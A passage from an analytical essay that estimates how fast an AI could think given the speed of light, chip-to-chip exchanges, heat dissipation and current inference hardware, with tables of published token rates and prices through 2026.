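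biological: 120 metres per second × 0.005 seconds = 0.6 metres across

electronic: 2.1×10⁸ metres per second × 0.005 seconds = 1,050 kilometres across

Spheres of these widths have the volumes that Bostrom gives. For the electronic brain, he assumed that signals travel at 70% of the speed of light, roughly their speed in glass fibre. At the full speed of light, the sphere could be 1,500 kilometres across, with a volume of 1.8×10¹⁸ cubic metres. Bostrom calls the electronic system eighteen orders of magnitude larger than the biological one, but he is comparing volumes, which grow with the cube of the diameter. The electronic system's diameter is only 1.75 million times as large, which is the ratio of the two signal speeds.

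Signals inside the brain probably travel at no more than about 30 metres per second, so the biological figure is too high. At that speed, the largest diameter falls to 15 centimetres and the volume to 1.8 litres. A human brain takes up about 1.3 litres, which is close to the maximum size for a 10-millisecond round trip. The astronomer Gregory Laughlin wrote in the magazine Nautilus that if our brains and neurons were ten times bigger and our nerve signals no faster, we would have a tenth as many thoughts in a lifetime.

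### How the limit shrinks as speed rises

Bostrom's electronic sphere would pass signals between its parts no faster than a human brain does. His calculation therefore shows how big a machine could be at human speed, not how fast a machine could think. To find the limit for a faster mind, suppose that it needs as many internal round trips per thought as a brain. If it runs 10,000 times faster, each round trip has to take a ten-thousandth of the time:

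largest diameter = signal speed × brain's round-trip time ÷ (2 × speed-up factor)

The table gives the result for signals in glass fibre, at 200 million metres per second. The middle column uses Bostrom's 10 milliseconds.

| Speed-up factor | Brain's round trip: 1 ms | Brain's round trip: 10 ms | Brain's round trip: 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 km | 1,000 km | 10,000 km |
| 100 | 1 km | 10 km | 100 km |
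| 1,000 | 100 m | 1 km | 10 km |
| 10,000 | 10 m | 100 m | 1 km |
| 1,000,000 | 10 cm | 1 m | 10 m |

Under Bostrom's 10-millisecond limit on signal delay, a mind 10,000 times faster than a person could fill a large building but not a city. A mind a million times faster would have to fit within a metre.

Bostrom chose 10 milliseconds as an example, and he notes that delays within the central nervous system range from less than 1 millisecond to 100. Sandberg's *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999) gives some support to the shorter end. It compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time the system's parts take for one step. For a human brain, it uses a width of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a step of 1 millisecond, so both times are 1 millisecond. A round trip would then take 2 milliseconds, and a mind running 10,000 times faster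 could be 20 metres across.

The 100-millisecond column is probably too lenient. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the brain's response time at about 100 milliseconds and attributes it to the brain's size and signal speed. But a signal could make about ten round trips across the brain in that time, so the figure fits a whole response better than one trip.

Estimates based on whole responses allow much larger minds. Sandberg calculated that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be at most 30,000 kilometres wide, the distance light travels through a vacuum in 100 milliseconds. *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness* (2025) applies the same calculation to a unified conscious mind, using 100 to 500 milliseconds, and gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 kilometres. Both estimates allow time for a signal to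 cross the mind once, so a mind whose thoughts need ten round trips would have to be much smaller.

Better cables would not raise these limits by much, since replacing glass fibre with a vacuum would increase every diameter in the table by only half. Sandberg (2018) observes in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that communication has essentially reached its ultimate speed, while computation is still far from its physical limits.

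Bostrom cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", a kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre that computes as fast as quantum mechanics permits. It could run a simulated brain 3.8×10²⁹ times faster than the original if enough of the work could happen in parallel. A one-litre sphere is about 12 centimetres across, so light takes 0.8 nanoseconds to cross it and return. If a signal's round trip across the brain took 10 milliseconds, and the simulation needed as many round trips across the whole sphere, it could run only about 12 million times faster than the brain, however quickly the matter computed.

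### The limit for a present-day model

A present-day language model would have to be much smaller than 100 metres to think 10,000 times faster than a person. The target is one token every 10 microseconds, and the chips have to fit all of a token's exchanges into that time. *LIMINAL* counts three exchanges per layer, or 183 per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 378 for Llama 3 405B:

10,000 nanoseconds ÷ 183 exchanges = 55 nanoseconds per exchange

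10,000 nanoseconds ÷ 378 exchanges = 26 nanoseconds per exchange

Light in fibre travels 11 metres in 55 nanoseconds and 5 metres in 26. The chips could be that far apart if each one sent its results to the others without waiting for a request. If a chip has to request the data, or wait for confirmation that another chip is ready, messages have to travel in both directions, and the limits fall to about 5.5 metres for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.6 metres for Llama 3 405B.

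These distances assume that signals travel for all of the time allotted to each exchange. If reading memory, calculating and operating the links took up half of that time, the distances would halve. On the other hand, *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) counts only two exchanges per layer, which would make the distances 50% longer.

A single rack would fit within most of these limits. DeepSeek's group of 40 servers, in a row about six metres long, would be slightly too long for 183 round trips. At a million times human speed, the machine would have to shrink to between 2.6 and 5.5 centimetres across, about the width of one large chip.

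The limit for a brain-like mind was 100 metres, and the number of round trips accounts for the whole difference. If people think at 10 tokens a second, each token takes 100 milliseconds, which is enough for ten round trips of 10 milliseconds. DeepSeek-V3 needs 18 times as many and Llama 3 405B needs 38 times as many, so their largest diameters are smaller by the same factors. The general rule is:

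largest diameter = signal speed × time per thought ÷ (2 × round trips per thought)

Round trips add up only when each depends on the one before, since messages sent at the same time add no extra delay. A model that needed only ten exchanges in a row per token could be as wide as the brain-like mind. Nobody knows how few such exchanges a machine could use and still think as well as a person. Judging by the brain, the number might be low, but each step in the brain may do more than one layer of a model.

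### Erdil's kilometre-wide chip

In the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the engineer who proposed a separate multiplying unit for every weight expected such a machine to run about a million times faster than a brain. Erdil objected that it would be too wide, using the example of a chip with 10¹⁵ multiplying units. An H100 fits about 564,000 of them into roughly 1,000 square millimetres, so the larger chip would need nearly two billion times as much silicon, or about 2 square kilometres.

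Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometre. If a single clock had to keep the whole chip in step, it could tick only about 300,000 times a second. This is 300 times the 1,000 ticks a second that the engineer assumed for the brain, far short of a million times. The clock would have to be slower still if a signal needed to cross the chip several times per tick.

The engineer replied that modern chips don't work from a single clock. He would divide the units among about 10,000 chips connected by light, with a cluster of chips for each layer and a separate clock for each region. (For 10¹⁵ units, 10,000 chips would be far too few, because at the H100's density each chip would cover about 177 square metres.) He would also pipeline the work, so that each unit started on a new input as soon as it finished the last. Another participant added that the clock could keep its speed while messages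 between regions took more cycles, just as processors now wait more cycles for memory than they used to.

Erdil asked whether the effect on the delay per token would be similar. For a single stream of text, it mostly would be. A pipeline works like an assembly line, which produces more cars per day without building any one car faster. Since a language model writes one token at a time, a single stream would leave most of the pipeline empty.

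Separate clocks do help by letting each layer work at full speed within its own part of the machine. Suppose the 2 square kilometres held 100 layers, each in a square about 140 metres wide, and each layer needed one signal to cross its square. In fibre, the 100 crossings would take about 70 microseconds per token, which is about 1,400 times human speed. If every layer needed a signal to cross the full 1.4 kilometres, the machine would be ten times slower. Keeping each layer together therefore recovers much of the lost speed, but the machine would still be far short of a million times human speed.

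Stacking the silicon would help much more. Erdil suggested this because chips with very slow clocks might give off so little heat that engineers could build upwards. If each layer of silicon were one millimetre thick, 2 square kilometres of it would fill 2,000 cubic metres, or a cube less than 13 metres wide. Light in fibre would cross that cube in 63 nanoseconds. A hundred crossings would take 6.3 microseconds, so if distance were the only limit, the machine could think about 16,000 times faster than a human, which is above the 10,000-fold mark.

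### Heat in a small space

The stacked machine would have a serious problem with heat. It would contain as many multiplying units as 1.8 billion H100s, and each H100 draws 700 watts:

10¹⁵ units ÷ 564,000 units per H100 × 700 watts = 1.2×10¹² watts

The cube would use 1.2 terawatts, about a third of the world's average electricity generation. Each square metre of its surface would have to release more than a gigawatt of heat, almost 20 times as much as a square metre of the Sun's surface. Heat would stop engineers from building this machine long before the speed of light limited how fast it ran.

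The 1.2-terawatt figure assumes that every unit multiplies in every clock cycle. A brain does far less work than that, because most synapses are inactive at any moment. Erdil estimates that one H100 does about as much computation as a brain. If so, a brain-like mind would need only 7 megawatts to run 10,000 times faster, and 700 megawatts to run a million times faster.

Heat still becomes the tighter limit at high enough speeds. A machine that does the same thinking twice as fast uses twice the power, but the speed of light requires it to be half as wide. It then has an eighth of the volume, so it gives off 16 times as much heat per cubic metre. The heat per cubic metre therefore increases with the fourth power of the speed-up factor. The table applies this to the brain-like mind with 10-millisecond round trips.

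| Speed-up factor | Largest diameter | Power at the H100's efficiency | Watts per cubic metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 km | 0.7 megawatts | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 100 m | 7 megawatts | 13 |
| 100,000 | 10 m | 70 megawatts | 130,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 m | 700 megawatts | 1.3 billion |

A cabinet of servers that draws 100 kilowatts gives off about 70,000 watts of heat per cubic metre. The brain-like mind would give off as much per cubic metre at a speed-up of about 85,000, when it was 12 metres across. To go faster, engineers would have to pack the hardware more densely or make it more efficient. At a million-fold speed-up, every part of the machine would have to give off more heat per cubic metre than the bare silicon of a modern processor, with no space for cooling pipes.

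The estimate of the brain's computation could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, but because of the fourth power, that would change the speed at which heat becomes the limit by a factor of only about three. Heat is therefore probably not the obstacle for a brain-like mind at 10,000-fold. It is even less of an obstacle for a present-day model, which needs 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token by Erdil's figures. At 100,000 tokens a second, such a model would need the computing power of 10 to 100 H100s, which draw 7 to 70 kilowatts. The exchanges would limit its speed long before heat did.

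Very large machines also have trouble getting rid of heat, because the heat they produce grows with their volume while the surface that releases it grows only with the square of their width. Sandberg calculated the largest sphere that could cool itself by radiation alone. If its parts could tolerate 600 kelvin (about 330°C), its maximum radius in kilometres would be 22 divided by the watts it produced per cubic metre. A solid ball of hardware that produced as much heat per cubic metre as that server cabinet could be only about 60 centimetres across. Real machines pump the heat out with air or water, and Sandberg suggests putting radiators outside the machine. But the pipes take up space and push the parts further apart, which lengthens the communication delays.

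### When a thought doesn't need the whole machine

All of these limits assume that signals must cross the entire machine at every step, which isn't how a brain works. Sandberg points out that people can react quickly, even though the brain as a whole takes hundreds of milliseconds to act, because small, fast subsystems handle most perception and movement by themselves. Slower systems that involve more of the brain guide them when necessary. He conjectures that a larger mind could have more such levels, and that the highest could be very slow without much harm to its performance.

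This objection is a good one, because the limit depends on how many long trips must happen one after another. A design that keeps most of its traffic local can therefore be much larger. If only one round trip in ten had to cross the whole machine, and the others were too short to matter, the 10,000-fold mind could be a kilometre wide instead of 100 metres.

The average distance between two random points in a sphere is only about half its diameter, but today's language models benefit little from this, at least when engineers divide each layer among all the chips. Every exchange then involves every chip, and none can continue until data from the farthest one arrives.

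Sensors and motors are easier to place far away. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* notes that if an agent only receives data from a sensor or sends commands to a motor, the distance does not directly slow its thinking. Its information about the world is older, and its actions take effect later.

### A fast core with a slow store

A mind could also keep the parts it uses constantly in a small, fast core and store everything else farther away. One reader of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* suggested running a small part of a network at a very high frequency, and thought a model could decide which part of itself to run at full speed.

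Suppose the core thinks at 10,000 times human speed, producing a token every 10 microseconds, and its store is one kilometre away. A request takes 10 microseconds to reach the store and return, so the core waits for the time it takes to produce one token, or a tenth of a second of subjective time. If it sends one request every 100 tokens, it loses about 1% of its speed.

With the store 100 kilometres away, each request takes a millisecond, long enough for the core to produce 100 tokens. This is equivalent to a person waiting ten seconds, about the time it takes to get up and fetch a book. Consulting the store every 100 tokens would halve the core's speed, but consulting it every 10,000 would again slow it by only 1%. The core could also avoid some waits by requesting information before it needed it. Because most of the store would be idle at any moment, engineers could spread it out and cool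 it easily.

The arrangement only works if the core can think well by itself between requests. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, would need to make requests too often, even though it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. It chooses new experts in each of 58 layers, and it cannot choose a layer's experts until the token reaches that layer. If the experts were a kilometre away, the 58 round trips would take 580 microseconds per token, 58 times the target. A fast core would need a model that could predict much further in advance which parts of its knowledge it would use.

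### Minds the size of planets

Sandberg designed three enormous computers to explore what physics permits. The least massive, Zeus, is a sphere of nearly solid diamond with a radius of 9,000 kilometres. That is slightly less than the 9,760 kilometres at which he estimated diamond would collapse under its own weight. Zeus's processing nodes, each 0.3 millimetres across, could change state in about a picosecond (a trillionth of a second).

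Only about 1% of the links in Zeus run between distant nodes, but these links would take up over 2,000 times as much space as the nodes. Sandberg therefore put the nodes in a shell about 1,350 metres thick and filled the interior with connections. A node that sent a message to the far side would go through about 120 billion steps before it received a reply.

Light takes 120 milliseconds to cross Zeus and return, 12 times Bostrom's 10 milliseconds. If each of Zeus's thoughts needed as many round trips across the whole sphere as a human thought needs across a brain, Zeus would think at a twelfth of human speed, even though its parts would be billions of times faster than neurons and its total throughput would be immense.

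Uranos, Sandberg's second design, is a swarm of computers surrounding a star at the Earth's distance from the Sun. A message between two distant parts takes 660 seconds on average, so a round trip takes 22 minutes. If a thought that takes a person one second required 100 of these round trips, it would take Uranos more than 36 hours. His third design is a 100-kilometre ball of quark matter, an extremely dense material that may exist inside neutron stars. It is far smaller than Zeus, but its parts would run so fast that waiting for a message from each other would last even more of their steps.

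In his 2018 paper, Sandberg describes the parts of such large systems as causally disconnected because they cannot affect each other within one processing cycle. Each part would have to act on old information about the rest. A planet-sized machine could still contain a vast number of very fast minds, and Sandberg's idea of slow upper levels could let them work as one. The whole system would change its plans slowly, but its parts could keep working in the meantime.

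Laughlin used a similar argument to limit the size of any thinking being. He estimated that signals cross a human brain about 2 trillion times in a lifetime, at one millisecond per crossing. A brain the size of the solar system, he wrote, would need longer than the age of the universe for the same number. This is true only if the solar system is taken to extend well beyond Neptune. Light crosses Neptune's orbit in about 8 hours, so 2 trillion crossings would take around 2 billion years, compared with almost 14 billion for the age of the universe. The conclusion does hold for a brain the size of our galaxy. Laughlin counted about 10,000 crossings since the galaxy formed, but a width of 100,000 light years and an age of more than 10 billion years suggest a figure closer to 100,000. Signals cross a human brain that many times in less than two minutes.

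## Designs that shorten the distance or need fewer exchanges

To produce a token every 10 microseconds, a present-day language model would have to fit within a few metres, and its chips would have to exchange results far faster than they do now. Engineers are building hardware in which data travels shorter distances, and they are changing how models generate text so that each token needs fewer exchanges.

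### Weights kept on the chip

Groq and Cerebras build processors that hold a model's weights in on-chip memory, beside the circuits that use them, instead of fetching them from separate memory chips for every token. According to Patel and Singh, a Groq chip reads its memory at about 80,000 gigabytes a second, ten times as fast as NVIDIA's B200, but holds only 0.23 gigabytes. By their count, a 70-billion-weight model runs on 576 of these chips, which give each user about 300 tokens a second.

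Cerebras fits more memory into one place by making a single chip from each wafer, the disc of silicon that manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips. Its WSE-3 chip is a square 21.5 centimetres wide with 44 gigabytes of memory.

The table compares the WSE-3's published specifications with the designs Kozyrakis modelled. The last column gives the number of chips or wafers needed just to store Llama 3 405B at one byte per weight.

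| Design | Memory | Bandwidth | Time to read the whole memory | Needed to store Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate memory, current (modelled) | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 24 ms | 5 |
| Separate memory, next generation (modelled) | 192 GB | 18 TB/s | 11 ms | 3 |
| Memory stacked in 3D (modelled) | 36 GB | 30 TB/s | 1.2 ms | 12 |
| On-chip memory (modelled) | 0.5 GB | 117 TB/s | 4.4 µs | about 790 |
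| Wafer (modelled) | 11 GB | 2,250 TB/s | 4.9 µs | 37 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 (published) | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 2.1 µs | 10 |

A wafer also shortens each exchange. Kozyrakis assumes an exchange takes 800 nanoseconds across a wafer of 25 connected chips, about half of what LIMINAL allows for a large group of separate chips. At that speed, Llama 3 405B's 378 exchanges take about 300 microseconds, which raises its maximum speed from 1,760 to 3,300 tokens a second. That is 330 times human speed if people think at 10 tokens a second. Light in fibre would cross the wafer in about a nanosecond, so the circuits cause almost all of that delay. A model that produced a token every 10 microseconds would have time for only 12 of these exchanges, enough for four layers.

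Reading the weights takes up little of a wafer's time. At the WSE-3's bandwidth, reading a 70-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight takes 6.7 microseconds, which would allow 150,000 tokens a second. In April 2025, Cerebras claimed a record of 2,500 tokens a second for Llama 3.3 70B. That is 400 microseconds per token, of which reading accounts for less than 2%. Most of the rest is probably spent moving intermediate results across the silicon and starting each step.

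Larger models need several wafers. To run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Cerebras puts a group of consecutive layers on each wafer (Cerebras, 2026). The exchanges within a layer stay on one wafer, and only a short list of intermediate results moves to the next wafer.

Each of these hops takes 2 microseconds in the company's newest machine, the CS-4. Cerebras says the CS-4 can deliver more than 1,000 tokens a second on models with over 50 trillion weights, but this is doubtful if each pass yields one token. At 4 bits per weight, such a model would fill 569 wafers, and the 568 hops between them would take 1.14 milliseconds, longer than the 1 millisecond available for each token. Futurum's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* gives the same speed for models with over 10 trillion weights. A model of that size would need about 113 hops, taking 0.23 milliseconds, so this version of the claim is more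 plausible.

The extra speed takes a lot of power. According to SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, the CS-4 uses the same wafer as its predecessor but runs its clock twice as fast, with far more power and no more memory. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* cites an estimate of 120 to 140 kilowatts per rack. With three wafers per rack, Llama 3 405B would need four racks and about half a megawatt.

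Kozyrakis found that designs with on-chip memory were nearly ten times less cost-effective than ordinary ones at low speeds per user, but more cost-effective at the highest speeds. On short texts with Llama 3 70B, the modelled wafer was 1.6 times faster for each user and did at least ten times as much work per watt at that speed. The study also found that these designs could not handle contexts of 128,000 tokens. That limit may not apply to Cerebras, because its wafer holds four times as much data as the modelled one and the company says it runs Sol with its usual context settings.

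### Stacked memory and circuits for one model

Stacking memory on top of the processor increases speed but reduces capacity. Kozyrakis's stacked design has 7.5 times the bandwidth of current memory and three-eighths of the capacity. It roughly doubled the speed of Llama 3 405B for each user. The speed rose much less than the bandwidth because exchanges between chips took as long as before.

Faster memory doesn't have to affect answer quality, since the chips can do the same arithmetic with the same weights. Cerebras says this is true of its version of Sol. Another way to save time is to build one model's weights into the circuits, but the first product of this kind did change the model.

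In February 2026, the programmer Simon Willison reported that Taalas, a Canadian start-up, had built a chip that ran Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens a second, or one every 59 microseconds. That is 1,700 times human speed. To fit the model into hardware, Taalas stored each weight in 3 or 6 bits. The company called this compression aggressive, and it usually makes answers worse. The weights also can't be changed, and the model was already 19 months old. The chip takes about 1.8 microseconds for each of the model's 32 layers. At the same speed per layer, Llama 3 405B, which has 126 layers, would produce about 4,300 tokens a second, not counting any delay from communication between chips.

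### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding spreads the exchanges of one forward pass over several tokens. Suppose a small model guesses four tokens ahead, and each guess has an 80% chance of passing the large model's check if the ones before it passed. Every pass also yields one token from the large model itself, so the average is:

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.36 tokens per pass

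Llama 3 405B would then need about 112 exchanges per token instead of 378. If each of the small model's guesses takes 5% as long as a full pass, four of them add 20% to the time, and the speed-up is 3.36 ÷ 1.2, or 2.8. With an acceptance rate of 50%, the speed-up falls to 1.6.

Longer guesses soon stop helping, because one wrong token makes all the later ones useless. At 80% acceptance, the average can't exceed five tokens per pass, however far ahead the small model guesses. An average of 100 would require at least 99% acceptance. Output quality doesn't drop, because the large model checks every token. But the speedup depends on how predictable the text is, so it is probably smallest for the most difficult thinking.

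### Shallower models and overlapping work

Removing layers reduces the number of exchanges proportionally, but it also removes steps of computation. Smaller models are also faster, but their output is somewhat worse. OpenAI describes GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a very fast coding model from February 2026, as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex. When Willison asked both to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the regular model was much slower, but its pelican was "a lot better". This one comparison is weak evidence, but it fits the general pattern.

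Designers can also let the attention step and the large multiplications in a layer start from the same input, so that the chips can combine both results in one exchange instead of two. However, the multiplications can then no longer use the result of the attention step. This makes it a different model, which developers have to train and then test to see whether it is as good.

Another option is to overlap the steps of the work without changing the model. Ordinary software runs thousands of small programs on a chip in sequence, and starting and stopping each one takes time. A system called TileRT combines them into one program that keeps running, so some parts of the chip can fetch weights while others multiply or send results.

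In *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) measured TileRT running GLM-5.1, a model with 744 billion weights, on eight B200 chips. It produced 494 tokens a second, compared with 136 for the best conventional system at the same numerical precision. By their figures, the eight chips could read the necessary weights about 1,500 times a second, so reading took at most a third of the time even with TileRT. TileRT serves only one request at a time, and each type of model requires a lot of new engineering work.

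### Writing many tokens at once

Diffusion language models, which fill in blanks instead of writing in order, need far fewer passes than there are tokens in the answer. According to an explanation reprinted on Willison's weblog, they are trained on texts in which some or all of the tokens are blank. After each pass, the software keeps perhaps a tenth of the predictions and runs the model again with those in place, so the text is finished after ten passes.

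A diffusion model that writes a 1,000-token answer in ten passes, with as many exchanges per pass as Llama 3 405B, would need only 3.8 exchanges per token. At 800 nanoseconds each, they would take 3 microseconds, well within the 10-microsecond target. But tokens from the same pass cannot build on each other, so the model gets only ten sequential steps, however many tokens it writes. Writing a hundred times faster therefore may not make it a hundred times faster at a long chain of reasoning.

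Actual diffusion models have been much slower than this. Willison recorded Google's Gemini Diffusion at 857 tokens a second in May 2025. In June 2026, he received 2,409 tokens from its successor, DiffusionGemma, in 4.4 seconds, which is at least 500 a second. Google claimed that Gemini Diffusion performed as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, but Willison had seen no independent tests at the time. Even if Google was right, Flash-Lite was one of its cheapest models, so the comparison does not show that diffusion can match the best ordinary models.

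### The speeds of 2025 and 2026

Most of the highest published speeds come from companies with a commercial interest in them. The best independent figure for a very large model is 981 tokens a second, measured by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reports that the test ran the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) claims up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, also on Cerebras hardware. Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* describes a test in which the CS-4 reached more than 4,400 tokens a second on the smaller gpt-oss-120b.

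The earliest figure in the table is a benchmark from *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the note on Gwern Branwen's website. The speed-up factors assume that people think at 10 tokens a second.

| Date | Model and number of weights | Hardware | Tokens per second | Speed-up factor | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or earlier | Llama, 70 billion | Cerebras | 1,500 | 150 | Benchmark cited in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* |
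| April 2025 | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Cerebras | 2,500 | 250 | Vendor (Cerebras) |
| May 2025 | Gemini Diffusion, undisclosed | Google | 857 | 86 | Independent (Willison) |
| October 2025 | SWE-1.5, hundreds of billions | Cerebras | up to 950 | 95 | Vendor (Windsurf, quoted by Willison) |
| February 2026 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Taalas | 17,000 | 1,700 | Vendor (Taalas, reported by Willison) |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, undisclosed | Cerebras | over 1,200 | 120 | Vendor (OpenAI, quoted by Willison) |
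| May 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion | Cerebras | 981 | 98 | Independent (Artificial Analysis, in VentureBeat) |
| June 2026 | DiffusionGemma, 26 billion | NVIDIA's cloud service | at least 500 | 50 | Independent (Willison) |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.1, 744 billion | Eight B200s | 494 | 49 | Independent (Shan and colleagues) |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, undisclosed | Cerebras | up to 750 | 75 | Vendor (OpenAI) |
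| August 2026 | gpt-oss-120b, about 120 billion | Cerebras CS-4 | over 4,400 | 440 | Vendor (Cerebras, in Techzine) |

The fastest system in the table is about six times too slow for a 10,000-fold speed-up, and it runs a small, old model. Kimi K2.6 is about 100 times too slow.

Generating text faster also speeds up whole tasks by less than the increase in token rate. OpenAI says Ultrafast mode runs Sol up to 14 times faster than its standard service. But in Cerebras's own tests, Sol finished a sample of professional tasks only 5.6 times faster, and difficult exam questions 6.9 times faster. If text generation was 14 times faster in those tests, it had taken up about 88% of the time on the professional tasks at standard speed, so even instant generation would have made them less than nine times faster.

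### Gwern's case that much more is possible

*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* argues that speeds like these are far below the limit. Its example is a programming task that a 70-billion-weight Llama model completed in 1.5 seconds on Cerebras hardware. Gwern lists ten ways to reduce the time and would not be surprised if together they cut it to about 10 milliseconds, which is 150 times faster.

Some of his suggestions concern hardware, such as faster clocks with better cooling, circuits that contain one model's weights, and chips that compute with light. Others would reduce the number of steps. A model could use a much larger vocabulary and a programming language designed for it, so that a whole program took only a few tokens. Engineers could shrink the model, merge several layers into one wide layer, or train it to reason in a few passes instead of writing everything out. To recover lost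 quality, they could run ten copies in parallel and choose the best answer.

Companies have since tried two of these ideas. Taalas put a model's weights into circuits, and Cerebras doubled its clock speed. The Taalas chip was 11 times faster than Gwern's 1,500 tokens a second, but its model was about a ninth of the size. This supports his view that specialised hardware can bring large gains, but it doesn't show that all the gains would multiply or that a heavily compressed model would write equally good programs. The 150-fold estimate is an informed guess, and Gwern doubts that anyone would need complicated programs in milliseconds.

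### What speed costs

Operators usually earn more from the same hardware by running many conversations slowly. In one configuration that Shan and colleagues describe, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second reduced each chip's output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. For roughly ten times the speed, the operator would have to charge about 30 times as much per token to earn the same revenue. Steinhardt's square law, which ignores communication delay, implies that the cost would only triple.

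Most services therefore choose to run models slowly. VentureBeat reported that Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6 at 23 times the speed of the median cloud provider, which puts the median at only about 43 tokens a second.

Some customers will pay a lot for more speed. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged six times the normal price ($150 per million output tokens instead of $25) for 2.5 times the speed. *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please*, by SemiAnalysis, says SemiAnalysis put 80% of its AI spending into this mode in April. Many of its engineers refused to move to the newer Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode. Fast mode later slowed from over 100 tokens a second to about 70, compared with about 40 for the standard service.

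Fast modes have since become cheaper. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Fast mode* listed $80 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and $40 for Opus 5.5, and still advertised up to 2.5 times the normal speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists the same speed increase for GPT-5.6 Sol at $40 and guarantees more than 80 tokens a second. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists $100, twice OpenAI's standard price for the model. OpenAI did not publish a price for Ultrafast mode when it announced the preview.

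Shan and colleagues point out that an operator with ordinary GPUs can switch them between fast and slow service by changing software, while one that has bought specialised chips has to keep finding customers who will pay for speed. Large buyers have taken that risk anyway. Patel and Singh report that in January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028, in a deal worth over $10 billion.

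### Agents that nobody watches

People waiting at a screen want the first word quickly and the rest at a comfortable reading pace, but an agent working alone needs neither. *Human-Less LLM Serving* measured how much output operators lose by providing this responsiveness anyway. In tests with a 32-billion-weight model and long contexts, typical settings reduced total output by 20.4% when agents sent a constant stream of requests, compared with 1.9% for traffic like that of human users. The strictest settings reduced it by 60%. However, a prototype that didn't guarantee this responsiveness produced only 5.3% more than a standard system, so the gain in practice may be modest.

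These results give operators a reason to run unwatched agents more slowly and in larger batches. Anthropic similarly recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks and fast mode for interactive work.

But agents can also make speed more valuable. A person gains little once text appears faster than they can read, while a program can use each token as soon as it arrives. An agent may also take hundreds of steps in a row, so delays add up. OpenAI says its researchers commonly leave experiments running overnight, and it expects Ultrafast mode to let them fit several rounds into a working day. Shan and colleagues expect agents to make up a growing share of the users who pay for extreme speed.

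Which incentive is stronger probably depends on how urgently someone needs the result. A company whose website has failed will pay for a fast agent to repair it, even if nobody reads the agent's reasoning. If the agent is sorting old files for next week, the company will probably choose the cheapest tokens, and the operator can run the agent alongside hundreds of others.

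## Delays between separate AIs and while waiting for the world

A fast AI also has to wait for things outside itself. It sends messages to other AIs, runs programs and asks people for decisions, and thinking faster doesn't shorten any of these delays. Each delay lasts 10,000 times longer to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed than it would to a person.

### The subjective speed of light

The length of a delay in units of the fast mind's own thinking is its subjective time, which is the elapsed time multiplied by the speed-up factor. In an essay of 2011, the writer Jacob Cannell applied the same idea to light. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a person has a million times as long to wait for a signal, so light seems to it to move a million times more slowly:

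300,000,000 metres per second ÷ 1,000,000 = 300 metres per subjective second

Cannell compared the speed of light, as a fast-thinking AI would experience it, to the speed of a jetliner. But at 10,000 times human speed, light covers 30 kilometres per subjective second, about four times the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

To a mind a billion times faster than a human's, light would seem to travel at 30 centimetres per second, about a fifth of normal walking speed. Cannell gave a figure ten times too high, 300 centimetres per second, and called it a slow walking pace. He made the same error for the distance light travels in one tick of that mind's 100-gigahertz clock, giving 3 centimetres instead of 3 millimetres. The core of such a mind would therefore have to be even smaller than the desktop computer he imagined.

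The table shows how long a message and its reply would take in glass fibre.

| Distance | Elapsed time | 100 times human speed | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km (a large data centre) | 10 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 4,000 km (a continent) | 40 milliseconds | 4 seconds | 6.7 minutes | 11 hours |
| 20,000 km (the far side of the Earth) | 0.2 seconds | 20 seconds | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |

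Actual delays are longer because cables do not run straight and the equipment along the way adds time. Cannell put a typical worldwide delay at 200 to 300 milliseconds, which is up to 50 subjective minutes for an AI thinking 10,000 times faster than a human.

The fastest very large models now run at about 100 times human speed, so the delay caused by distance is equivalent to only seconds for a human. At 10,000 times human speed, two AIs in the same data centre could still talk without awkward pauses, but a conversation across a continent would be more like an exchange of emails. An AI producing a token every 10 microseconds could write 20,000 tokens while waiting for an answer from the far side of the Earth.

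### How close together fast minds would live

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected fast minds that work together to move close to each other. Keith Henson, an early space activist, calculated how close in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. He imagined people who had uploaded their minds to computers and ran at a million times human speed, and he assumed that a conversation needs a reply within two subjective seconds:

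largest distance = signal speed × longest acceptable delay ÷ (2 × speed-up factor)

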